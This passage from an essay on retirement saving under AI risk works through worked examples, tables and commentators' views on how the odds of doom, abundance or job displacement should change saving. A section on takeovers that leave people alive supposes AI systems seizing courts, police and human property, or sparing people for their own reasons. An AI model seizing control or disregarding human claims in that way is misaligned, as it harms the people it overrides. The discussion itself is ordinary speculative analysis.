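Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, reaches a similar conclusion while taking the years before doom into account. He advises people to save most, but not all, of what they would otherwise have saved for retirement, to do the most important things on their wish list early, and to give fun a somewhat higher priority. He writes that living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, but after that it feels empty. In terms of the formula, he thinks E rises quickly with the first extra dollars and then hardly at all.

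He also describes benefits of saving that arrive before any catastrophe. People who are not ready for a normal future will feel stress about it, and so will those who love them. People also find it harder to admit that a prediction was wrong if it has ruined them. Mint also gives peace of mind for himself and his family as one reason he is planning for a retirement he thinks he may well not reach.

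Peace of mind belongs in E, because a person has it even in a world that later ends. Take again the dollar that adds 1 unit if a woman spends it today and 2 units if she saves it for retirement. If she has a 30% chance of reaching retirement, the saved dollar is worth 0.6 units on average, so she should spend it. If having savings also gives her 0.4 units of comfort in the meantime, the two choices are equally good. This reason to save is strongest for people who worry about money. For someone who worries more about missing out on life, comfort is a reason to spend.

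Saving also limits a person's options less than it may seem to. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus the income tax they owe. The tax advantages outweigh the penalty after some years, though not for someone who expects a catastrophe within two years. He is much more cautious about debt, apart from a mortgage. A loan due in ten years lets a person spend more only if she doesn't plan to repay it, and she will have to repay it if the world survives.

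He also argues against overconfidence. He has seen people make drastic choices based on predictions that he thinks spread through a social circle without much evidence, and he asks readers whether fear of AI could be spreading the same way. Andreas Kirsch, the former Google DeepMind researcher, also cites uncertainty. Imerazante reports that Kirsch understands why some colleagues have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it.

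Uncertainty about the yearly risk of catastrophe has a large effect on retirement planning. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If she used the average, 10.5%, for every year, she would calculate a 3.6% chance that the world lasts thirty years. But the chance is 74% if the risk is 1% and close to zero if it's 20%, which averages to 37%, about ten times as high. She should therefore save a good deal more than the 10.5% figure suggests.

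### Takeovers that leave people alive

Extinction would make money worthless to everyone, but an AI takeover might not. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that different kinds of doom call for contradictory plans. For gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their affairs while the economy booms, it suggests that the best plan might be to save now and enjoy the money during the decline. Such a world counts as surviving for a saver as long as her money still buys things, however bad it is in other ways.

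Commenters on *AGI and the EMH* disagreed about whether money would keep its value if one superintelligence dominated the economy. One thought the company controlling it might outcompete every other business and make their shares worthless, and that prices and interest rates might stop mattering. Another replied that a company can outcompete others only by trading with them, and that trade has to go both ways. If the AI stopped trading, it would either run the whole world as a single company, which would end the use of money, or operate separately and leave the human economy intact, unless it chose to destroy it.

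The reply is right that an AI needs customers who can pay if it wants to sell things. But an AI that had no use for customers might still want the land, metals and electricity that people own. It could ruin the human economy by taking them, even without intending to.

There are better reasons to think AI systems might respect human property. If many of them owned assets and traded with one another, they would need rules about who owns what. Most would have reason to oppose a rule that let the strong take from the weak, because it would threaten every system except the strongest. The same rules might then protect human savings. Those savings might also be such a small part of a much larger economy that honoring them would cost the AI systems almost nothing.

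However, a bank balance is only a claim that courts and police enforce, and after a takeover AI systems would control both. Colonial powers often enforced property rights among their own settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. Even if honoring people's savings took few resources, AI systems that don't care about people would have no reason to do it.

Some people think an AI might at least spare human lives. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the idea goes back at least to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. In one version, the AI can't rule out that it is inside a simulation whose makers will reward it for leaving people alive. Another relies on acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to do the same. Soares has argued that decision theory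 will not save humanity this way.

Another suggestion is that an AI would keep a small human population as a backup to restart its machines after a disaster. A reader commenting on *Living with AGI* objected that sealed, highly redundant systems would be more reliable than people, who are unpredictable.

Even if these arguments are right, they give people little reason to save. An AI that kept people alive as a backup, or to please the makers of a simulation, would have a reason to feed them but would not need to honor their pensions.

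Even a small chance that savings survive a takeover can be a strong reason to save. Suppose someone puts a 40% chance on an AI takeover and guesses that one takeover in ten would leave people alive, with their savings intact but no wages. That is a 4% chance overall. If she would have only a third as much to spend there as in an ordinary retirement, and γ = 2, an extra saved dollar would be worth nine times as much to her there. The 4% chance would then be as strong a reason to save as a 36% chance of an ordinary retirement. But nobody has good evidence for the one-in-ten guess, and at one in a hundred the equivalent chance of an ordinary retirement falls to 3.6%.

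Takeovers can also favor spending. If people survive but their money doesn't, a house, tools, good health or a practical skill could still be useful. Someone who had spent money on these beforehand would be better off than someone with the same sum in a pension. The condition that D is the same for every option then fails, even though money is worthless.

### Experiencing only the surviving worlds

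The decision rule doesn't need the LessWrong commenter's many-worlds claim that people will experience only the worlds in which they survive. Suppose a man is choosing which of two tents to pack for a camping trip that bad weather may cancel. He can ignore the chance of cancellation because his choice of tent won't matter if he stays at home, even though he would still experience that weekend. Likewise, someone choosing between two pension funds can ignore the chance of doom because the choice won't matter if doom happens.

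The claim about experience doesn't support saving more, either. Physicists who accept many worlds give each branch the same probability that other physicists give to the corresponding outcome, so a person's average wellbeing is the same. The claim would also justify unreasonable risks. A person who counted only the worlds in which she survives would play Russian roulette for a small prize, as long as losing meant instant death.

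The claim also leaves out the years before the catastrophe. If 99% of worlds are lost within twenty years, as in the commenter's example, someone who saves heavily gives up things she would have enjoyed in every world but lives to spend the money in only 1% of them.

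## How far the odds of doom should shift spending

Someone who considers the years both before and after a possible catastrophe will usually do best to spend somewhat more than she otherwise would but keep saving. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* came to the same view without any arithmetic, writing that short timelines might justify smaller retirement savings but probably not none. If the danger may arrive within a few years and then pass, the calculations suggest cutting savings by surprisingly little.

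### Five years against forty-five

A forum user called lexande replied to the story of Alice and the exploding Earth with a version that leaves out Bob and the vacation home. Alice has $5 million, including both her savings and everything she expects to earn, and plans to spend it evenly over 50 years, at $100,000 a year. Her utility is logarithmic and her money earns no interest. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If it doesn't, she will live the other 45 years as planned.

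With spending at $100,000 in every year, Alice gains by moving a dollar from the later years to the first five. She is certain to enjoy an early dollar and has only a 50% chance of enjoying a late one. But as she moves more money, her early spending c₁ rises and her later spending c₂ falls, so an extra early dollar adds less and a late one adds more. She should stop when they are worth the same to her:

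1/c₁ = 0.5 × 1/c₂

This makes c₂ half of c₁. Her $5 million has to cover five years at c₁ and 45 years at c₂, so

5c₁ + 45 × 0.5c₁ = 27.5c₁ = $5,000,000

Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and then, if the world survives, $91,000 a year. She has an even chance of living 5 years or 50, so she can expect to live 27.5 years on average. With logarithmic utility and no interest, this year she should spend her money divided by that number.

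The next table compares this plan with others that also use up the $5 million. The last column gives the change in spending, applied to every year of the original plan, that would be worth as much to her as switching.

| Spending a year for five years | Spending a year afterwards | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
| $150,000 | $94,000 | +2.7% |
| $182,000 | $91,000 | +3.1% |
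| $250,000 | $83,000 | +1.8% |
| $300,000 | $78,000 | −0.6% |
| $550,000 | $50,000 | −23% |

The best plan is only as good for Alice as spending a steady $103,100 a year. If she triples her spending for five years, she does slightly worse than if she had ignored the danger. Lexande's example of an overreaction, spending $550,000 a year and then $50,000 a year, is as bad for her as losing almost a quarter of her income for life.

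In lexande's version, utility is zero at $100 a year, because it is hard to survive on less. That choice affects how good being alive is compared with being dead, but not which plan is best, because Alice's spending doesn't change her chance of surviving each year.

### Other odds, other dates

The same method works for any date and any level of risk aversion. If the danger comes after n years, S is the chance of getting past it and γ is her risk aversion, then

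c₂ = S^(1/γ) × c₁

c₁ = $5,000,000 / (n + (50 − n) × S^(1/γ))

Each pair of figures in the table below is Alice's best yearly spending before the danger date and after it.

| Chance of doom | Date | Best plan, γ = 1 | Value of switching, γ = 1 | Best plan, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 5 | $110,000, then $99,000 | under +0.1% | $105,000, then $99,000 |
| 50% | Year 5 | $182,000, then $91,000 | +3.1% | $136,000, then $96,000 |
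| 90% | Year 5 | $526,000, then $53,000 | +77% | $260,000, then $82,000 |
| 99% | Year 5 | $917,000, then $9,000 | +527% | $526,000, then $53,000 |
| 50% | Year 20 | $143,000, then $71,000 | +6.1% | $121,000, then $86,000 |
| 90% | Year 20 | $217,000, then $22,000 | +61% | $170,000, then $54,000 |

Alice changes so little at 50% because she has only five years to enjoy the money. Cutting her spending by 1% over the later 45 years would raise it by 9% in the first five. Shifting more money forward soon stops being worthwhile, because after that change an extra early dollar is worth about 8% less to her and a late one 1% more.

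With twenty years to go, she can spread the extra spending over more years, so it rises less in any one year. A 1% cut in later spending raises earlier spending by only 1.5%, so she moves $857,000 forward instead of $409,000. A person who fears a catastrophe in the 2040s may therefore have reason to save considerably less, while someone who fears one in 2031 at the same odds may have reason to save almost as much as before.

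People who are more risk averse should change their plans less. With γ = 2, Alice responds to a 99% chance of doom as someone with γ = 1 would respond to a 90% chance, because the square root of her 1% chance of survival is 10%. She would mind being poor more if the world survived, and she gets bored with luxury sooner in the five years before.

If γ is 1 or more, Alice should spend everything only if doom is certain, because in these formulas no amount of earlier spending could make up for reaching year six with no money. With γ = 1, she should spend half of her $5 million before year five only if the chance of doom is at least 89%, and nine-tenths of it only if the chance is at least about 98.8%. With γ = 2, those thresholds rise to 98.8% and 99.98%.

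Expecting extinction very soon doesn't justify saving nothing either. Suppose Alice sees a 90% chance of extinction next year, has logarithmic utility, and will be safe for 49 more years if she survives. She should spend about $847,000 this year and keep the remaining 83% of her money. Chow and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in *AGI and the EMH* that there is no reason to save today if humanity will very probably go extinct next year. They were right that she would save less, and their argument about interest rates needed only that.

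In a later discussion of retirement accounts, lexande wrote that only people very confident that AI will go well or badly can justify a major change in their spending, and that everyone else should save almost as much as if they had never heard of AI. The 50% row for year five supports this, since Alice still keeps 91% of what she would otherwise have kept for later. At year 20, with the same odds, the figure falls to 71%, which most people would call a major change. The claim is therefore about right for dangers a few years away but too strong for those that may arrive mid-career.

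Shared abundance affects this calculation the same way doom does, as lexande pointed out. A 25% chance of doom and a 25% chance of shared abundance in year five would lead Alice to the same $182,000 and $91,000, if her savings added nothing in the rich world.

### If the danger doesn't pass

The result in Alice's example depends heavily on the assumption that the danger comes on one date and that anyone who gets past it is safe for decades. Many people who worry about AI don't expect that. If the risk continues at the same rate, survivors have far fewer years to pay for on average, and the case for spending now is much stronger.

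How much to spend now depends on the risk after the next decade as well as the risk during it. Two people could both have Alice's $5 million, her 50 years and her logarithmic utility, and both put the chance of doom within ten years at 50%. The first thinks that if humanity gets through the decade it will have solved the problem, so she should spend $167,000 a year for ten years and $83,000 a year after that. The second thinks that every later decade will be as dangerous as this one, so she should spend an average of $258,000 a year in the first decade, $129,000 in the second, and so on down to $16,000 in the fifth.

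So the chance that advanced AI arrives well after the median date matters as much to a saver as the headline odds. Someone who had stopped paying into a pension explained why in a discussion called *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. Progress such as Google's Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI's video generator Sora had changed this person's mind, more by shortening the tail of late dates than by bringing forward the median. Two people can share a median and need very different pensions if one thinks advanced AI might still be forty years away and the other is sure it will come within fifteen.

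### Interest and debt

So far Alice's money has earned nothing. Suppose she can invest her $5 million at 3% a year above inflation. If she was perfectly patient and saw no danger, she would spend $100,000 in the first year and raise her spending by 3% a year, reaching $426,000 in the fiftieth. With a 50% chance of doom in year five, she should start at $182,000 and reach $205,000 in the fifth year. If the world survived, she would cut her spending to $105,000 in the sixth year, then raise it by 3% a year to $387,000 in the fiftieth.

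The danger raises her early spending by 82% and lowers her later spending by 9%, just as when her savings earned no return. With logarithmic utility, the return gives her more dollars later but makes each one less valuable, and the two effects cancel. The value of switching plans is still 3.1%.

But a person with $5 million who had always planned to spend the same amount every year could spend $189,000 a year at 3%. If she then learned of a 50% danger in year five, the best plan for a perfectly patient person would start at $182,000. That is slightly less than she was already spending, because her level plan already spent more in the early years than a perfectly patient person's would.

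Alice can run into trouble if much of her $5 million is future wages, because she has to borrow to spend them early. Suppose she earns and spends $100,000 a year and can borrow at 5% above inflation. The first dollar she borrows gives her a dollar of enjoyment now, and she has to repay it with interest in only half of all cases. At 5% a debt doubles in about fourteen years, so borrowing is worthwhile only if she would repay it sooner than that. Lexande thought Alice probably wouldn't bother to shift her spending if she had to pay interest or give up returns. That seems right for interest on a long loan, but it is less convincing for forgone returns, since a patient saver would have planned to spend those returns later anyway.

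### Denkenberger's rule of thumb

David Denkenberger's rule of thumb in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* is to multiply normal savings by X, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by retirement. He offered it as a simple substitute for a more complicated model he had started to build.

If Alice applies the rule to everything she keeps for the years after the danger, the result is exactly lexande's overreaction. Without the danger, she would keep $4.5 million for those 45 years. If X is 50%, she keeps half of that, which gives her $550,000 a year to spend before the date and $50,000 a year after it.

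That test is unfair to Denkenberger, because he meant the rule for retirement contributions, and Alice's later years include decades in which she would still be working. A better test is a worker who earns $100,000 a year for 30 years and is then retired for 20, with no return on his savings. Normally he would spend $60,000 a year throughout and save $40,000 a year while working. Suppose there is a chance that money will stop mattering on the day he retires. The table gives the share of the normal $40,000 that he should save.

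| X, the chance that he will need the money | Denkenberger's rule | Best plan, γ = 1 | Best plan, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 44% |

The rule's figure is too low in every row, by a little when AI is unlikely to arrive and by a lot when it is likely. Denkenberger wrote that his initial calculations indicated that people might need to save somewhat more than that to be as confident as before of not running out of money.

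The reason is that half the savings pay for only half a retirement. A worker who does retire needs the whole amount, however likely it was that he wouldn't. Half the savings would pay for a normal retirement only if something like a fair annuity doubled survivors' savings. The rule would be right at a 50% risk for someone who minds poverty less than these formulas assume, with γ at about 0.7, but economists usually assume that γ is 1 or more.

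A fixed percentage also doesn't show when to save. Suppose the same 50% danger is spread evenly over the worker's 30 years and ends when he retires, with γ = 1 and still no return. He should then save only about $6,000 in the first year, $24,000 in the tenth, $39,000 in the twentieth and $52,000 just before retirement, by which time he has about 78% of the normal amount. If his savings earned about 2.3% a year, he would have no reason to start late, because the return would match the yearly risk.

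Denkenberger made exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon and for people whose employers match their contributions. He thought the first group should save more, though he suspected that becoming adaptable would help them more than savings. If an employer matches contributions dollar for dollar, a worker with a 50% chance of losing both still gets back one dollar on average for each dollar he puts in. The worker should take the whole match, even if he doesn't otherwise save more than usual.

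In the comments, Vasco Grilo pointed Denkenberger to a financial life model built by Joel Becker. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, lists Becker as a former technical staff member with a background in academic economics. Grilo had not tried the model but thought it seemed comprehensive. Denkenberger replied that it takes advanced AI into account and is "way better than my heuristic". Their exchange is a reason to prefer a full model to a rule of thumb, but neither of them reported what the model recommends, so it gives no evidence on how much to save.

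### Changing the plan as the years pass

All these plans assume that people decide once. In practice, they will learn more about AI each year, and they can also learn something from the world's survival. If the worker's 50% danger over 30 years comes from a risk that is the same each year, and he is still alive after 15, his chance of reaching retirement has risen to 71%. Under Denkenberger's rule, he should by then be saving 71% of the normal amount. In defending the rule, Denkenberger noted that most of his readers were young and could reconsider.

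Dickens (2026), who writes about charitable giving, worked through a similar problem in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, asking how quickly to give away a fund that would stop being useful once AI transformed the world. He wanted to give equal amounts each year until then, but didn't know the date. If the date was equally likely to be five or ten years away, he would spread half the fund over five years and half over ten, giving away 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a spread of possible dates around a median of seven years, he arrived at about 20% in the first year and smaller amounts later. He advised recalculating before every donation, because another year without transformative AI changes the odds.

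Dickens spread gifts evenly for reasons such as waiting for better information about charities, so his percentages don't carry over directly to spending on food and holidays. A person with logarithmic utility spending the same fund on herself should use 13.3% a year for five years and 6.7% a year for the next five. With γ = 2, the figures are 11.7% and 8.3%. Averaging the plans for each possible date, as Dickens and Denkenberger both do, leaves too little for a person who lives to the later date.

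Expecting to know more soon barely changes what Alice should spend today. Suppose that in two years she will find out for certain whether the world will end in year five. With γ = 1, she should still spend $182,000 in each of those two years. With γ = 2, she should spend $139,000 instead of $136,000. The news changes how she uses the rest. If it is bad, she has three years to spend more than $4.6 million, and if it is good, she has $97,000 a year for 48 years. With γ = 1, learning the answer early makes the whole plan worth 18% more than an even $100,000 a year, compared with 3.1% more if she never gets a warning.

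She can benefit from a warning only if she can get at her money. Some people avoid retirement accounts for this reason, but Jeff Kaufman argued in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that even for unusual optimists and pessimists, the chance of wanting money at retirement is large enough to plan for, and that savers can reach the money sooner than they think. In the United States, people who pay into a Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded from taxed income, can move it to an individual account and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty, though some have to leave their employer first. The growth is harder to take out early.

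Spending is harder to reverse. People who stop saving early in their careers can start again without losing too much if the catastrophe doesn't come. If the worker on $100,000 a year spends his whole wage for ten years and then changes his mind, he can still have $50,000 a year for the remaining 40 years, instead of the $60,000 he would have had. If he changes his mind after twenty years, he can have only $33,000 a year for the remaining 30. In both cases he needs to keep his job until he retires, because he can't rebuild his savings without it.

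He can limit the damage by deciding in advance on the least he could bear to live on. Suppose Alice needs $30,000 a year before any spending adds to her wellbeing, and her utility is logarithmic in what she spends above that. At a 50% chance of doom in year five, she should spend $157,000 a year for the first five years and $94,000 a year after that. At 99%, she should spend $672,000 a year and then $36,000. Without the minimum, she would have left herself $9,000 a year for the later period. So long as she thinks survival is possible, she first sets aside $1.35 million for basic needs in the 45 later years, whatever the odds.

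Dylan Richardson raised a more radical omission in the comments on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*. He argued that if a person is only a chain of connected psychological states, saving for old age is a bit like saving for somebody else, and more so the further off retirement is. He thought this might justify saving for a retirement five or ten years away but not for one much later. Like extra impatience, this argument reduces saving even if AI poses no danger. But even if Alice's older self is like a stranger, that older self depends entirely on what Alice saves, and nobody else has agreed to provide for her.

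Some people already save and spend in line with these calculations. In a discussion called *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person described shortening their timeline by about twenty years within a few months, and compared it to receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling and took antidepressants. They were still saving for retirement, but also spending more freely on quality of life and throwing more parties with loved ones.

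## If growth explodes: is saved money worth less or more?

Lexande treated shared abundance like doom because savings would add nothing to a person's life in either case. That is true only if the boom reaches people who own nothing. If the gains go to the owners of companies and machines while wages collapse, people may have only their savings to live on. So people who ignore the risk of doom and expect explosive growth can give opposite advice about saving, depending on who they think will get the gains.

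### Musk's promise of abundance

*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) sets out the predictions behind the advice Musk gave in January 2026. Musk expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. Within five years, he says, people with no savings will get better medical care than anyone can get today. He also predicts that goods, services and education will stop being scarce, and that everyone will have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income".

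IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* quotes Elon Musk as saying at first that retirement savings will be irrelevant if any of the predictions he discussed on the podcast are true. But savings could still matter if some of them came true, for example if AI surpassed all human intelligence and a few companies owned all the AI. By October he had dropped the condition. NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026) reports that he called saving for the distant future "pointless" in a post on X.

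People without wages would still need an income, and Musk wants the government to pay it. Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026) reports that in April he called federal checks the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He doesn't expect the checks to cause inflation, because he thinks output will grow faster than the money supply. But according to Gizmodo, he had given no clear answer in January when the podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, asked whether the government would tax company profits to pay for such an income.

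Pension specialists doubt that the gains will spread automatically. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School accepts that AI could raise productivity and cut costs, but she still expects retirement security to depend heavily on personal savings. The wealth manager Kristin Pugh points out that earlier breakthroughs raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly.

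Past technologies are a weak guide to explosive growth, though. If the economy became 100 times larger and the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would take 1% of output. If the economy only doubled, the same payment would take half. Musk's promise would therefore be easier to keep if growth explodes than in a moderate boom that still puts many people out of work.

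### Laine and Gleave

Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people) predicts the opposite, that money would buy results more easily than ever. By capital he means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that buys them. Talent is hard to buy today because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. An AI system that does excellent work can be copied as many times as its owner can pay for the computers to run it. People who have only their work to sell would then lose most of their bargaining power.

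Laine thinks this would also weaken the reasons for a state to support its citizens. Governments have paid for schools and welfare partly because strong countries needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. A state that runs on AI would not need them, so it would support people only out of kindness or because voters could still make it. Even a generous country might not pay people in other countries, which matters to anyone living outside the countries where the AI companies are based.

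Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises what Laine expects to happen to wealth. Everybody would have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same rate of return, and nobody could get ahead by working or founding a business. People would therefore keep their present wealth ranking, and anyone who started with nothing would still have nothing.

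Laine accepts that governments could use the wealth from AI to end material poverty. He worries more about power and ambition in a society where nobody can rise, and he wasn't giving advice on personal finance. His argument for saving is strongest for people who care about their rank. In the world he describes, people who only want to live comfortably would need savings if the state didn't provide for them.

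Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reports that Adam Gleave saves more because superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs. He estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe over several decades, including 5% within the next few years. If the 15% were spread evenly over thirty years, the yearly risk would be about 0.5%. That is too small to change a savings plan much, but a moderate chance of losing his wages could change it a lot.

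### The value of a saved dollar

To compare these views, a saver can calculate what one more saved dollar would be worth to her in each surviving world and then take the average:

value of a saved dollar = sum of (probability × return × marginal utility)

Each world's probability assumes that doom doesn't happen. The return is what a saved dollar has become, after inflation, by the time she spends it. The marginal utility of spending c is c^(−γ). Spending today is set at 1, so a dollar spent today is worth 1.

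Suppose a woman gives a 60% chance to ordinary continuity, in which she spends as much as today and a saved dollar doubles. She gives 30% to shared abundance, in which she spends 100 times as much as today and the dollar grows tenfold. She gives the last 10% to displacement, in which she can spend only half as much as today, but the dollar grows fivefold because the economy is booming.

| Surviving world | Probability | Spending | Return | Score, γ = 2 | Score × probability, γ = 2 | Score, γ = 1 | Score × probability, γ = 1 |
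|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuity | 60% | 1 | ×2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Shared abundance | 30% | 100 | ×10 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Displacement | 10% | 0.5 | ×5 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | | 3.2 | | 2.2 |

With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to her in displacement as today, and she has five of them, which gives a score of 20. In abundance she has ten dollars, but each is worth a ten-thousandth as much as a dollar today. Displacement therefore accounts for more than 60% of the value of saving, even though she thinks abundance is three times as likely. With γ = 1, displacement accounts for 45% and abundance for about 1%.

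A saved dollar would be worth 2 to someone certain of ordinary continuity. Adding a 30% chance of abundance would reduce that to about 1.4. If γ = 2, also adding a 3.3% chance of displacement would bring it back to 2, and if γ = 1, it would take about 7%. With γ = 2, a saved dollar is also worth 2 to someone who puts 90% on abundance and 10% on displacement. Musk's forecast would justify saving nothing only if he were nearly certain that the gains would reach everyone.

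These figures are only illustrations, and the total depends most on the displacement figures. With γ = 2, the total falls from 3.2 to 2 if savings only double in displacement, or if state payments let her spend 80% of what she spends now. If she could spend only a quarter, the total would rise to 9.2. Many people have little to fall back on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of American adults said they had enough saved for three months of expenses.

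### The first dollar and the last

The test gives the value of the next dollar she saves, and that value falls as her savings grow. The table below shows how much of her present spending she should move to the future, on top of what she already saves. It assumes that she is perfectly patient and that the present and future last equally long.

| Beliefs about the surviving worlds | First dollar, γ = 2 | Best extra saving, γ = 2 | First dollar, γ = 1 | Best extra saving, γ = 1 |
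|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ordinary continuity | 2.0 | 12% | 2.0 | 25% |
| 60% continuity, 40% abundance | 1.2 | 3% | 1.2 | 8% |
| 60% continuity, 30% abundance, 10% displacement | 3.2 | 11% | 2.2 | 19% |
| 90% abundance, 10% displacement | 2.0 | 4% | 1.1 | 1% |

With γ = 2, moving a tenth of the probability from abundance to displacement raises the best extra saving from 3% of her spending to 11%, still slightly less than she should save if she expected an ordinary future. The first dollars she saves help her enormously in displacement, but they also grow fivefold, so saving a tenth of her present spending is enough to restore her standard of living there.

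The risk of displacement is therefore a strong reason to have some savings, but a weaker reason to save more than people normally do. Gleave's decision to save more makes sense if he thinks displacement is likelier than 10% or would leave him with almost nothing. The best figure is 15% if the chance of displacement is 20%, with the extra probability taken from abundance, or if the chance is 10% and displacement would leave her a tenth of her present spending.

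*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post, predicts that most of its readers won't have time before AGI to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives if their labour becomes worthless, but it still recommends an emergency fund. Savings can be useful without replacing a whole income, since someone who can spend only half as much as she does now gains more from each extra dollar than she would today.

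### Can anyone use a planet?

The low score for abundance depends on the assumption that very rich people get little from more money. People who doubt that savings will matter after a boom often argue that living in a good house instead of a cheap apartment makes a real difference to someone today, but owning a whole planet staffed by superintelligent servants instead of half of one would make hardly any.

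The utility formula gives the same answer if γ = 2. Raising spending to 100 times today's level would add 0.99 units of utility, and any further increase could add no more than 0.01. Halving today's spending would lower utility by 1 unit, as much as unlimited wealth could raise it. Utility of this kind is bounded, meaning it approaches a ceiling as spending grows. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because every doubling of spending adds the same amount.

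Growiec and Prettner asked how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in exchange for an economy that grows 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. At that rate, the economy would become 100 times larger in about 18 to 25 years. With what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might even prefer not to develop transformative AI. The expected gains could outweigh extinction only if utility from wealth has no ceiling.

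An individual saver needs more than utility without a ceiling to make saving for abundance worthwhile. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, her saved dollar still scored only 0.1 in abundance. If her savings had grown 100-fold, as the whole economy did, the score would have been 1, half the score in ordinary continuity.

Saving for abundance makes sense for someone who would still value more money when she was very rich. If doubling her money doubled her computing power, and that let her live twice as long or run twice as many copies of her mind, her γ might be close to zero. The saved dollar in the example would then be worth 4.7, with 3.0 of that from abundance. Some people also expect money to buy greater intelligence, energy or health, which they would value far more than a second planet.

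Even these people may doubt that their own savings would make a difference. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* expects sums such as $107,500 and $300,000 to have no measurable effect on the share of resources outside the solar system that an average person could someday control. $300,000 is only about six ten-billionths of the world's $500 trillion in assets, but the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and the same fraction of them is at least 60. Whether 60 stars are better than the 20 that $100,000 would bring depends on what a person would do with them.

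Some things would stay scarce even if robots made everything else. The same post predicts that consumer goods will become much cheaper but land and rent will stay expensive. If everyone became 100 times richer and land prices rose in proportion, a dollar saved today that had grown to ten dollars would buy a tenth as much land as a dollar buys now. Someone who mainly wants a garden in a particular city would then do better to buy it now than to save for it.

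### When high returns raise saving

Explosive growth would probably bring high returns on investments, which affect saving in two ways. Each dollar a person saves would buy more later, which encourages her to save more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she could also save less and still reach the same standard of living later, which they call the income effect.

Risk aversion determines which effect is stronger. Suppose a perfectly patient woman has $100,000 now and will have no other income later. If each saved dollar becomes R dollars, the share she should save is

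1 / (1 + R^((γ−1)/γ))

| Return | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ×2 | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| ×10 | 91% | 50% | 24% |

With γ = 1 the two effects cancel, as they did for Alice. At the usual values of γ, high returns alone are a reason to save the same share as before or less.

Other income can matter much more than the return to how much someone should save. If γ = 1 and saved money grows tenfold, a woman who earns $100,000 now should save nothing if she expects to earn $1 million later, but $50,000 if she expects to earn nothing later. The economy might be growing equally fast in both cases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects similarly to the theory that people borrow when they expect to be richer: economic growth isn't really one thing.

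### A race to own the machines

The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which people save more because they expect to lose their wages. In Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers. How many AI workers a household gets depends on how much capital it owns that day, compared with other households:

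household's share = (its capital / average capital)^λ

The full formula also divides by the average of this quantity, so the shares add up to the total AI labour. If λ (lambda) is 0, every household gets an equal share, as if the government had given each worker a machine that earned the worker's old wage. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour. If λ = 4, it gets 46% more.

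Each household in the model saves to get ahead of the others. Maresca took the odds of transformative AI arriving in each year from two forecasts. One was by Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The other, from Metaculus, had it arriving sooner. The table shows interest rates in the first year after people start to expect transformative AI.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
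|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that claim and wants a high rate in return. Profits from capital fall because everybody is buying it.

Maresca predicts higher interest rates, as do Chow and colleagues, but for opposite reasons. Maresca's model with λ = 0 is close to the model of Chow and colleagues without the risk of extinction. In that case, households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. When λ = 1, they start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. So we can't tell from high interest rates alone whether people expect to share in the boom or are racing for a place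 in it.

All households in this model begin equally rich and have the same beliefs, so they all save the same amount and end up with the same share of AI labour. They give up years of spending, and none of them gets ahead. But if only a few people expected AI to replace labour, they could get ahead, because the others would not be saving more to compete with them.

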